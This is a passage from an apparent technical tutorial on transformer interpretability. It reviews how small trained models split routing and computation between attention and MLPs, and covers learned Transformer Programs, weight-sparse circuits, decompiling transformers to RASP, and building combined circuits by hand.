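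They also applied the unembedding after every attention layer and every MLP to see how accurate the output would be at that point. In the 12-layer model, accuracy rose sharply after MLPs near the end. In the one-layer model it rose only after the MLP. (The caption of one supporting figure attributes the jumps to attention layers, but their discussion of the same results attributes them to MLPs.)

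Like the similar test on the digit model, this method misses an answer in a form the unembedding can't decode. Ramesh and colleagues didn't ablate the components either. But there is a mathematical reason to expect the MLP to matter more here than in the digit model.

Take two functions on the digits 0 and 1. One keeps the digit as it is and the other swaps 0 and 1. Suppose a head fetches the function token and the digit with fixed attention weights, and the model has no MLP. Each token then makes its own contribution to the logits, so the margin of 1 over 0 is $s_f + t_x$ for function $f$ and digit $x$. The correct answers require

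$$s_{\text{keep}}+t_0<0,\quad s_{\text{keep}}+t_1>0,\quad s_{\text{swap}}+t_0>0,\quad s_{\text{swap}}+t_1<0 .$$

Adding the outer two inequalities makes the sum of all four terms negative, but adding the inner two makes the same sum positive, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four inequalities. An OV circuit can apply a fixed table by itself, such as adding 1 to a digit, but it can't use another token's contribution to choose the table in this way. For that, the model needs an MLP or attention weights that change with the tokens.

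The evidence that attention selects and the MLP applies comes from attention maps and accuracy measurements on models that didn't have to permute anything. It doesn't extend to the direct model that combined a permutation with a table, although dividing the work between attention and the MLP would be a natural solution there.

### One addition circuit for numbers and variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model can use one component in two ways. The paper's model adds two numbers modulo 59. Each operand can be a number or a variable defined earlier in the prompt, so if a = 42 and b = 17, the answer to b + 19 is 36. In the actual input, the plus sign comes before the operands and the equals sign comes after them.

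The model has two layers with one head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and no biases or normalization. Exoo and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP because they found it unnecessary. The remaining MLP comes after the second attention layer and has 512 hidden units.

For b + 19, the first head copies the name b into the position of 17 and copies information about both operands to the equals sign. The second head then makes the equals sign attend to 17 and 19. It attends to 17 because the equals sign and 17 now both contain information about b. This resembles an induction head, except that the second head passes the number to an MLP instead of writing it as the answer.

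If the operands are already numbers, the second head reads them directly. In either case, the MLP's input at the equals sign is close to the sum of what the second head writes for the two numbers. Exoo and colleagues compared prompts such as b + 19 and 17 + 19 and found very similar input vectors. They then computed only

$$\mathrm{MLP}\big(e_m W_{OV}^{(2)} + e_n W_{OV}^{(2)}\big)\,W_U$$

for every pair of numbers $m$ and $n$, where $e_m$ and $e_n$ are their embeddings. This gave the correct sum for 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs, or all but about two. The rest of the model is therefore unnecessary for addition once the right numbers are available.

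The model uses the same MLP for variables and plain numbers partly because it has only one. But the MLP could have used different hidden units for each. The similar input vectors are better evidence of reuse because the architecture doesn't require them to be similar.

The model also worked on combinations missing from training. Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so were the versions where a variable replaced the 1 or the 3. Accuracy on a test set of withheld pairs was 99.4%. They also kept some variables out of certain operand positions during training, and accuracy was 99.6% when those variables appeared there in testing.

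The model learned to add plain numbers during about the first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, attention to the operands became much more accurate and the model rapidly improved on variables. It still failed when the variable b was the second operand, a case missing from its training data. This changed only between steps 14,500 and 16,000, as attention to b improved.

Exoo and colleagues also offer a theory of how the routing for variables can develop once a model can add. In a simplified model they assume that the first attention layer and the addition MLP already work, and that the second head attends to plain numbers. They calculate the first gradient step on problems with one variable. When there are many more numbers and positions than variables, its largest term is

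$$\sum_v u_v\,(u_v+p_T)^\top ,$$

where $u_v$ is what the first head writes for variable $v$, and $p_T$ is the position vector of the equals sign. The part $u_vu_v^\top$ raises the attention score between two places that contain the same variable. The MLP can already add, so the loss falls when attention gives it the right number. The routing learns to provide what the MLP accepts.

This is reuse, but within one model whose parts were trained together. The MLP's input also has to pass through that model's second OV circuit, so another model's attention layer might not produce a vector the MLP could use. The detailed analysis covers one training run. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times, and a different variable caused the late difficulty.

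### Why values can change in different places

In all four studies, attention moves information between positions, as it must in any transformer, but the place where the model turns one value into another is less predictable.

| Study | What attention fetches | How the value changes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and McClelland | the next item in the required order | it doesn't |
| Tang and colleagues | a slot, then the color that belongs there | attention reads the letter's color from the prompt |
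| Ramesh and colleagues | a function token and a data token | probably in the MLPs |
| Exoo and colleagues | two numbers | in the only MLP |

Turning A into red is a pointwise function, like adding 1 to a digit. In Tang and colleagues' task, the mapping appears in the prompt and changes each time, so the model can look up the answer with attention. Ramesh and colleagues' tables never appear in the prompt, so the weights have to store them and the function token has to select the right one. Exoo and colleagues' addition depends on two positions, so it isn't pointwise in the original sequence, but it becomes a calculation at one position once attention has brought both numbers there.

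Width may also affect which component computes a function. Ramesh and colleagues found that models with too small an embedding couldn't fit even their training data, but none of the four studies tested whether a narrower model would compute the same function in a different component.

Li and McClelland provide more direct evidence that the other tasks in training matter. When they trained a two-layer model only to sort, its first head attended mainly to other items of the same shape. Their six-task model didn't depend on this, since it kept most of its sorting accuracy when its first head could read only the task token. The two models sort with different first layers, so a second layer taken from the single-task model would probably need information that the six-task model's first layer doesn't provide.

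## Reading programs out of trained models

Most accounts so far came from attention plots, ablations and some guesswork, and nearly all left a component unexplained. A program that reproduces the whole model would leave fewer gaps. Some researchers restrict training so that the finished weights can be read directly as a program, while others train an ordinary transformer and translate it into one afterwards.

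### Training a transformer to be a program

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces transformers that follow rules similar to those of Tracr's compiled models but learn their programs from data. Their residual stream holds a list of named variables, each a one-hot vector with $k$ entries in its own block. It starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each component appends a new one without changing the earlier ones.

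A head has to choose one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also needs a table $W_{\text{pred}}$ of zeros and ones, with a single one in each row, which gives the key that each query looks for. The attention scores are

$$S = x W_Q\, W_{\text{pred}}\, (x W_K)^\top ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only pick out the chosen variables. Attention is hard, meaning that each position reads exactly one position. If several positions match, the head reads the nearest one, and if none match, it reads BOS. (A second kind of head counts matches instead of fetching a value.) An MLP reads two variables and writes one, so a lookup table describes it completely.

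Gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice, so Friedman and colleagues gave each choice a probability distribution over its options and trained the distributions. Early in training, the model uses soft mixtures of the options, which become nearly one-hot as training goes on. After training, the researchers kept the most probable option for every choice and printed the result as Python code. The code computes the same function as the final model.

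Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, a student project at TU Delft, give a simple example of a learned head. They trained a one-layer model to move every letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end. One of its heads learned this table:

| Position that reads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position it reads | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

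The table turns BOS a b c d e f h into BOS b c d e f h a. It also shows that only position 7 wraps around to position 1, so this head can't rotate a four-letter string by itself. The model's 100% accuracy doesn't reveal this restriction.

### Learned programs for reversal

With the vocabulary size and maximum length both set to 8, Friedman and colleagues' best reversal program got 99.79% of tokens right. The model has three layers with eight heads each, whereas the hand-written RASP program needs two layers with one head each. The learned program is 1,893 lines of Python, or 713 after automatic shortening, and they published it with their code rather than in the paper.

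Code that a person can follow line by line may not contain a recognizable algorithm. In a program that learned to sort, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the string and to a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 makes the model more likely to write 1 in the first two places, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to write 4 later on. This is a rule of thumb about where digits tend to end up, and the program combines many such rules.

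Sochirca and colleagues retrained the reversal program on longer strings and a larger vocabulary. The first two accuracy columns come from separate experiments with 20,000 strings, and the third from an experiment with 100,000:

| Vocabulary | Maximum length | 20,000 strings | 20,000 strings, again | 100,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 16 | 62.8% | 65.6% | 78.0% |
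| 16 | 16 | 42.1% | 47.2% | 51.0% |

They kept the number of layers and heads that had worked best at length 8, so a different design might do better. Friedman and colleagues did search over designs at the larger sizes, and accuracy still fell. In the hardest case, their programs trailed ordinary transformers by more than 50 percentage points. Weiss and colleagues' two-layer transformer reversed strings of up to 100 symbols with 99.9% accuracy, so reversal itself isn't the obstacle.

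Friedman and colleagues suspected that training fails to find good programs even though the architecture can express them. To test this, they adapted Weiss and colleagues' hand-written reversal program for a two-layer model. The first head finds the length by reading the position of the end marker. They used parts of this program as starting values, left the rest random and trained the model with the vocabulary size and the length both set to 16. The MLP's internal weights and the output weights always started at random.

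| What started at random | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the MLP's internal weights and the output weights | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| Also which variables the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Also which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Also the first head's matching table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Also which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
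| Also the second head's matching table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |

With the attention in place, the model usually learned the MLP's subtraction without help, so the main difficulty is learning where to attend. One run still reached 99.1% with a random matching table in the first head, so Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that a single random attention component is enough to make the model fail.

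In the row for the second head's variables, the model started with almost the whole correct program and still ended up slightly worse than one that started entirely at random. So when circuits are recombined, a correct part may be of little use if a neighboring part reads the wrong variable, even when the whole model can keep training.

### Transformers with few connections

A less drastic restriction keeps ordinary attention and continuous values but removes most of the weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights, counting embeddings and biases, is non-zero. They also made the activations mildly sparse, with about one in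 four non-zero.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many entries. A researcher can follow a single number from one weight to the next, which is hardly possible in a dense model, though the trained model is still not a program.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well with every other node mean-ablated. A node is a single neuron or a single entry that a component reads or writes, and a connection is one non-zero weight. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

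The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. Python strings can begin with a single or a double quote and must end with the same kind. The model does this as follows:

1. The first MLP writes two numbers at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote and so marks that a quote is there. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first number as its key. Its query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
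3. The same head uses the second number as its value. It carries this number to the end of the string, where a positive number leads to a double quote and a negative one to a single quote.

The MLP therefore classifies the token before attention moves it, whereas in the tutorial's account of the digit model, attention fetches a digit before the MLP changes it. When Gao and colleagues ablated the few nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks dropped sharply. The four components in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The others presumably serve other purposes, so even here a circuit isn't a separate module.

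Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. A head attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model treats it as flat. The full model made both mistakes. Because these inputs fall outside the original task, the successful predictions are better evidence for the description than the circuit's accuracy on that task.

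None of the 20 tasks is string copying, but one circuit resembles induction. It tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first assigns it a value, and a later head attends to that name and retrieves the value's type. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this circuit than of the one for quotes.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

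### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Both methods produce models that nobody would otherwise train. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, instead starts from ordinary GPT-2-style transformers. Earlier researchers had recovered RASP programs mainly from models that Tracr had compiled from RASP programs.

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the model without simplifying it. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be one-hot row vectors for the token and the position at place $i$. The residual stream starts as $x_i = t_iW_E + p_iW_P$, where $W_E$ holds the token embeddings and $W_P$ the position embeddings. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score of a first-layer head then splits into four terms:

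$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top = t_i A_{tt}\, t_j^\top + t_i A_{tp}\, p_j^\top + p_i A_{pt}\, t_j^\top + p_i A_{pp}\, p_j^\top ,$$

with $A_{tt}=W_EW_{QK}W_E^\top$, $A_{tp}=W_EW_{QK}W_P^\top$ and so on. The rows and columns of $W_{QK}$ are directions in the residual stream that mean nothing in particular. Those of the four new tables are tokens and positions. A head that reads the preceding position, for example, has large entries in $A_{pp}$ just beside the diagonal.

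Each term becomes one `select` line in a language called D-RASP, which uses softmax attention instead of RASP's true/false grid. The head's output becomes two new variables, one with the average of the tokens it attended to and one with the average of their positions. The MLP becomes an elementwise operation, which for now is the original MLP. A second-layer head can use any of these variables as a query or a key, so the same procedure works for later layers.

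Layer normalization divides each vector by a number that depends on the input. The rewriting is exact as long as a constant can replace this number without changing what the model does. Huang and colleagues train these constants and treat the model as decompilable only if it still behaves almost as before.

An exact program is rarely readable. One layer with one head already produces five variables, so each head in the second layer has 25 possible pairs of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

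### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues then look for a small part of the program that is enough on its own. They give each connection $e$ a probability $m_e$ of staying in the program, and replace the connections they remove with learned constants. Training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_m(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_e m_e ,$$

where the first term measures how far the predictions of the pruned model $M_m$ are from those of the original $M$, and a larger $\lambda$ favors a shorter program. They start with whole components so that they never have to write out millions of lines. Next they prune paths through several components, and finally the separate terms of the attention scores.

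The remaining tables and MLPs may still be hard to read. Huang and colleagues try to replace each with an operation from a small library, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". They accept a replacement if the model's predictions hardly change when it is in place. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in a similar way, by replacing parts of their addition model with the proposed algorithm.

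The final measure is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. Huang and colleagues require at least 90%, and their programs average about 95%. The library covers only some of the remaining components, including 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the MLPs. For the others, a person has to interpret a table of numbers or a set of example inputs and outputs.

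### An extracted program for copying

One of the models learned to copy strings in which every token is different. It has two layers with one head each and a residual stream of 64 numbers. In simplified form, the extracted program is:

```
prev   = aggregate(select(key position == query position - 1), token)
next   = aggregate(select(key prev == query token), token)
output = next, with a small bias towards EOS
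```

There is also a special rule for the separator, SEP, which looks for the token whose `prev` is BOS. On the input BOS C A B SEP, the first line stores BOS at C, C at A, A at B, and B at SEP. The other lines then work as follows:

| Current token | The head looks for | It finds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | `prev` = BOS | C | C |
| C | `prev` = C | A | A |
| A | `prev` = A | B | B |
| B | `prev` = B | no letter | EOS |

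This is the induction algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had suggested for the task, without claiming that trained models used it. Here it was extracted from the heads of a trained model. The program extracted from a model that copies backwards uses the anti-induction operation. Veitsman and colleagues had already found evidence of both induction and anti-induction heads through ablations in a much larger model.

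The sorting program needs only one layer. Each number attends to the numbers larger than itself, and most strongly to the smallest of those. After SEP 4, for example, the head attends to 10, 15, 4 and 9, but mostly to 9. The MLP then sharpens this mixture into a clear choice. If no larger number exists, attention spreads out and the MLP turns the result into EOS.

This method is simpler than the rules of thumb in Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, but the tasks differ. In Huang and colleagues' task, the numbers are all distinct and the model writes them one at a time, so at each step it only has to find the next larger number.

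In a counting task, a model given 12 and 16 has to write 12 13 14 15 16. In the program extracted from the trained model, a single table maps the current token directly to the next number, without an MLP. Attention only determines where to start and stop. Trained transformers can therefore add 1 without an MLP, as the permutation matrix for the digit task suggested, at least when the number to increase is already at the current position.

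### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Some of the results are:

| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Accuracy up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, distinct tokens | 2, 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copy, distinct tokens | 4, 4 | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | no |
| Reverse, distinct tokens | 2, 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | yes |
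| Reverse, distinct tokens | 2, 4 | 100% | 40.7% | 0% | no |
| Sort | 1, 1 | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | yes |

The paired copying and reversing models are all perfect at the lengths they were trained on, but only those that also handle longer strings could be decompiled into programs. The same was true of the other algorithmic tasks. Eight of the eleven had at least one model that generalized to longer inputs, and those models could be decompiled. The other three were binary addition, telling whether a string has an even number of ones, and copying strings of two symbols that may repeat. No model generalized on these tasks, and no program was found.

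The pattern was weaker for formal languages, where the model has to predict which symbols may come next. Decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14 languages on which models generalized, and for none of the other three.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per task that differed only in their random seed. They counted a model as generalizing if it got more than 90% of the longest inputs right:

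| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, distinct tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reverse, distinct tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, distinct pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Decompilation produced a program for at least one reversing model that did not generalize to longer strings, and for two such models on the interleaved task. It produced none for three models that generalized well on pairs of tokens. So although length generalization is a good guide to whether decompilation will work, neither guarantees the other. The nine reversing models yielded four different programs, so the program recovered for reversal depends partly on the seed.

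### What success and failure show

A short program that matches the model is strong evidence of how the model works. The copying program has few parts that could fit the data by accident, yet it must agree with the model at every step of a string that may be over 100 tokens long. It was also derived from the model's own heads by removing connections, rather than written separately to produce the same output.

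Huang and colleagues pruned the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens and then measured how well the programs matched them on new inputs from the same range. The agreement on long strings does not show that a program extracted from short strings would also match the model on longer ones. They also refit some MLPs and tables, so parts of a program may be approximations learned in refitting rather than read from the model's weights. They compared the copying program with its model only on strings of distinct tokens, and the two might behave differently when tokens repeat.

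Failure to find a program is much weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues see it as a sign that models that don't generalize use more tangled mechanisms, but their results for brackets show why this doesn't always follow. They trained models on balanced brackets nested up to 2, 3, 4 or 12 deep. The program they extracted for depth 4 attends equally to all tokens, which gives the proportions of opening and closing brackets, and an MLP compares them. The programs for depths 2 and 12 are similar. They couldn't extract a program from the depth 3 model, although it was 100% accurate at every length, because it stopped working when they changed its layer normalization. It may well use the same algorithm with a scaling step that the method can't remove.

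Whether a model can be decompiled also depends on the range of inputs the program must match. Six models were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer strings. When Huang and colleagues required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable. The method had failed on those three because it also had to reproduce the model's errors on long strings. The other three still could not be decompiled. They may have no simple program even for short strings, or this kind of pruning may be unable to find it.

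### Editing and recompiling a program

Written as a program, a circuit looks easy to change. To turn the copying program into a reversing one, we could swap `prev` and `token` in its second line:

```
next = aggregate(select(key token == query token), prev)
```

As in the hand-designed version, this head would also match letters already in the output, so the edit needs another rule to ignore everything after SEP. Such problems are easy to find in a program before anyone changes the weights.

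Whether the edited program can be turned into a working model depends on the method. In Friedman and colleagues' models, every line of code corresponds to particular weights, so changing an entry in a matching table changes the transformer in the same way. Their experiment with hand-set reversal parts turned code into weights, but it started from a hand-written program and trained the model afterwards. Huang and colleagues run models with library operations in place of learned ones, but only to check that the behavior stays the same. Neither group reports editing a learned program to do a new task and running the result as a new model.

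Gao and colleagues made a different kind of edit, which changes one signal during one run and leaves the weights as they were. They trained a sparse model together with a dense one, along with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The edit relies on the learned maps, so it doesn't show that the same program would be read out of both models.

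Recompiling an extracted program would also not restore the original weights. The copying model compares 150 tokens using a residual stream of 64 numbers, so its comparison table has a rank of at most 64, whereas the library's exact equality test has a rank of 150. The trained table only has to give the right token the highest score, and 64 dimensions are enough for that. A compiler that gives each token its own dimension, as Tracr does, would need a much wider model. Compressing that model could change its encoding, as happened with Lindner and colleagues' sorting program, and the new parts might then not fit the original model.

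## Joining two circuits by construction

If we write the weights of two circuits ourselves, we know exactly what each one reads and writes. We can then work out when joining them gives the right answer and what resources it requires. We can use these results as a standard for experiments on learned circuits. The two circuits can run side by side on the same input, or in sequence, with the second using the first's output.

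### Side by side

Suppose one circuit copies strings and another reverses them. The joined model gives each circuit its own block of the residual stream, so the vector at position $i$ is $x_i = (x_i^{\text{copy}}, x_i^{\text{rev}})$. Each head keeps its old weights, with zeros added for the other circuit's block. A copying head becomes

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{QK}^{\text{copy}} & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{OV}^{\text{copy}} & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

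Its attention scores are the same as before, and it writes only to the copying block. The two MLPs can share one layer if their weights are block-diagonal:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{\text{in}}^{\text{copy}} & 0\\ 0 & W_{\text{in}}^{\text{rev}}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} W_{\text{out}}^{\text{copy}} & 0\\ 0 & W_{\text{out}}^{\text{rev}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so neither half affects the other. After every layer, each block contains exactly what it would contain in the separate model.

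The heads have to stay separate, because a single head with both QK blocks would add their scores before the softmax. In the eight-letter layout, from position 15, copying reads position 8 and reversing reads position 1. A merged head would put about half its weight on each position and write a mixture of the two letters.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, state the general result in two propositions, one for single layers and one for whole models. They also allow a shared block that both circuits read but neither changes, such as the original input. The joined model then has the following size:

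| | First circuit | Second circuit | Joined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | $D_0 + D_1$ | $D_0 + D_2$ | $D_0 + D_1 + D_2$ |
| Heads in a layer | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | at most $M_1 + M_2$ |
| Hidden units in an MLP | $D'_1$ | $D'_2$ | at most $D'_1 + D'_2$ |
| Layers | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | at most the larger of $L_1$ and $L_2$ |

If one circuit has fewer layers than the other, Bai and colleagues add empty layers to it, and the residual stream carries its result unchanged to the end. Their transformers have no layer normalization and use ReLU instead of softmax, but the argument also works for softmax because each head still computes its own scores.

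### Choosing between two answers

The joined model computes both answers but has only one output. If its unembedding adds the logits from the two blocks, the input A B C | gives A and C equally high logits at the first step. The model needs a switch to perform one task at a time.

Attention can act as the switch between the two circuits. A marker, COPY or REVERSE, replaces BOS at the start of the sequence, and the OV circuits write nothing when they read a marker. The copying head gives REVERSE a score of 20 from every query position. If a matching letter has a score of 8, as in the earlier example, its weight drops to about $e^{8-20}$, or 0.000006, so the copying head writes almost nothing. COPY switches off the reversing head in the same way. This needs no extra layer, but the switch is only nearly exact because softmax never gives a position zero weight.

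A model can also choose between algorithms by comparing their results. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can run several versions of ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear relationship, on the examples in its prompt. It can then use a version that does well on examples held back for testing.

They also trained a transformer on regression problems with two levels of noise. It came close to the best possible predictor for each level, while transformers trained on one level did worse on the other. So a transformer can plausibly learn some method of selection through training, but the accuracy doesn't show that it has two separate circuits.

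### Why normalization breaks the separation

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by the entries' standard deviation. In a joined model, the average and standard deviation depend on both blocks.

Suppose the blocks are equally wide, each has an average of zero, and their standard deviations are $\sigma_{\text{copy}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rev}}$. Normalization then multiplies the copying block by the following factor, compared with its value in the separate model:

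$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{copy}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{copy}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{rev}}^2}} .$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, $r$ is 1 and nothing changes. If the reversing block's standard deviation is three times the copying block's, $r$ is about 0.45. An attention score is multiplied by $r$ twice, once through the query and once through the key, so a score of 8 becomes 1.6. At position 15, the attention weight on the correct letter falls from 0.995 to about 0.25. If the other fifteen positions all hold the same wrong letter, the copying circuit outputs that letter, even though no weight connects it to the reversing circuit.

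Larger weights could make up for a constant $r$, but $r$ can change with the input. One-hot codes reduce the problem, since a vector made of a one-hot token and a one-hot position always has the same mean and standard deviation. Normalizing each block separately is another solution, though it changes the architecture. Models that still work when a constant replaces the scaling factor, like those Huang and colleagues decompiled, are also good candidates for joining, because one can remove the division first.

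### In sequence: translating between codes

When two circuits run in sequence, the first must write its result in the encoding the second was built to read, and the second must read it at a later point in the model.

Take reversal followed by adding 1 modulo 4. Suppose the reversing head writes the digit $d$ as a one-hot vector $e_d$, but the adding circuit expects the circular code described earlier, $v_0=(1,0)$, $v_1=(0,1)$, $v_2=(-1,0)$ and $v_3=(0,-1)$. A matrix $T$ can translate between the codes before the quarter turn $R$ adds 1:

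$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ -1&0\\ 0&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_d T = v_d, \qquad e_d T R = v_{(d+1) \bmod 4} .$$

If the head fetches a 1, for example, $T$ turns it into $(0,1)$ and $R$ turns that into $(-1,0)$, the code for 2.

No matrix can translate in the other direction, from the circular code to the one-hot code. In the circular code, $v_0+v_2=0$, so any matrix maps $v_0$ and $v_2$ to vectors that sum to zero, but $e_0+e_2$ is not zero. In general, a linear translation exists only if every linear relation among the old codes also holds among the new ones. One-hot codes are linearly independent, so a matrix can translate them into any other code.

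An MLP can make this translation, although a matrix can't. Multiplying $v_0$ by $T^\top$ gives $(1,0,-1,0)$, and replacing negative numbers with zero turns this into $(1,0,0,0)$, which is $e_0$. The same steps work for the other digits, so four hidden units are enough. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model seemed to store a position as a single number where the original used a one-hot vector, so a component built for the one-hot code would need a non-linear translation to read that number.

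The fetched digit also has to be separate from everything else in the residual stream. If the head writes it in the same directions as the current token, the adding circuit receives the sum of the two digits' codes. Writing the head's output to an empty block of the residual stream avoids this, as does a translation that maps everything except the fetched digit to zero.

### Folding both circuits into one head

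The translation and the increment are both linear, so we can include them in the head's output matrix:

$$\sum_j a_{i,j}\,\big(x_jW_{OV}\big)\,T R = \sum_j a_{i,j}\; x_j\,\big(W_{OV}\,T R\big).$$

The right-hand side describes a single head with the old QK circuit and a new OV circuit. It gives the same result even when attention is blurred, because a linear function of an average is the average of the function's values. If the unembedding uses $T^\top$ to score each digit, the whole path from a fetched digit to the logits is

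$$T R\, T^\top = P - P^\top ,$$

where $P$ is the permutation matrix for adding 1. The right answer gets a logit of 1, the digit opposite it gets −1, and the other two get 0.

After folding, no component performs only the reversal or only the addition. Someone who examined the weights would find one head, even though we built it from two circuits. Failing to find a boundary between two functions in a trained model is therefore weak evidence against a two-step algorithm.

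If the adding circuit is an MLP, it can't in general be folded into the head, but the two still fit in one layer because the MLP comes after attention. The MLP then receives the average of the codes the head has read, rather than the code for a single digit. This works if attention is sharp enough, and the MLP can remove small errors. For example, a hidden unit that computes $\max(0, 2y-1)$ turns 0.005 into 0 and 0.995 into 0.99.

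Pointwise functions are easy to combine with routing because they need only the token that has just arrived at their position. Ramesh and colleagues observed that the two kinds of function can go in either order, which also makes combining them easier. If a pointwise function needs an MLP, placing it after the routing step fits both into one layer, while placing it before moves the routing to the next layer.

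### Two routing steps

Two routing steps are harder because the second depends on results at other positions. In an encoder, let $X$ contain one row for each position, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the attention weights of two heads in successive layers. If the second head reads only what the first one wrote, its output is

$$A_2\,\big(A_1 X\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)\,W_{OV}^{(2)} = (A_2A_1)\,X\,\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(2)}\big).$$

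The attention patterns multiply, as do the OV matrices, so the order now matters. Reversing A B C D and then moving the first letter to the end gives C B A D, but doing these steps in the opposite order gives A D C B.

Errors also compound from one head to the next. With 16 positions, and a score of 4 for the right one and 0 for the others, each head gives the right position a weight of about 0.78. After two heads, the correct letter has a weight of about 0.62, unless an MLP between them sharpens the result.

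One layer is sometimes enough. If both attention patterns are fixed rearrangements of one-hot positions, their product is also a fixed rearrangement, and a single head can use it. This fails when the second head's attention depends on content that the first head has moved, because the second head can't compute its attention scores until that content arrives. An induction head, for example, matches against the previous token, which an earlier head has stored at each position.

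### Chaining decoders

A decoder adds two complications, since it produces one token at a time and then reads it back as input.

The second circuit may need a letter of the intermediate string before the first circuit has computed it. In the eight-letter layout, the first circuit computes y0 at position 8 and y7 only at position 15. If the second circuit reverses the result again, it needs y7 at position 8, but it can't read a later position. Running the two reversing circuits one after the other therefore doesn't work. An ordinary copying circuit would produce the right letter at position 8, since reversing twice restores the string and the whole input is already visible there.

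The model can avoid this by writing the intermediate string in full before starting the final one, as in Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step format. This adds eight tokens here. The intermediate string occupies positions 9 to 16, so a second circuit built to read its input from positions 1 to 8 also needs a new position table, shifted by eight.

Joining the circuits can also fail because the joined model writes the second circuit's output, while a content-based first circuit may need to read its own output. For the input 2 0 3 |, the reversed string is 3 0 2, so the correct answer is 0 1 3. A content-based reversing head finds the 3, and the adding circuit correctly turns it into 0. At the next step, the current token is 0, so the head looks for 0 in the input and finds the token before it, 2. The model then writes 3 instead of 1.

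To fix this, the head has to subtract 1 from the current digit before looking for a match. It can do this if we change its QK circuit so that a query of 0 matches a key of 3, a query of 1 matches a key of 0, and so on. A head that reverses by position doesn't need this change because it ignores the digits already written. So even when the second circuit is pointwise, joining it to a decoder may require changing the first circuit, depending on the algorithm that circuit uses.

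### Sharing the same neurons

Joining circuits side by side leaves most of the new weights at zero. A network of width $D$ can hold $D/d$ separate circuits of width $d$. The circuits' blocks cover only $Dd$ entries of each $D \times D$ weight matrix, and the rest are zero. With $D=1000$ and $d=4$, the network holds 250 circuits, and 99.6% of the entries are zero.

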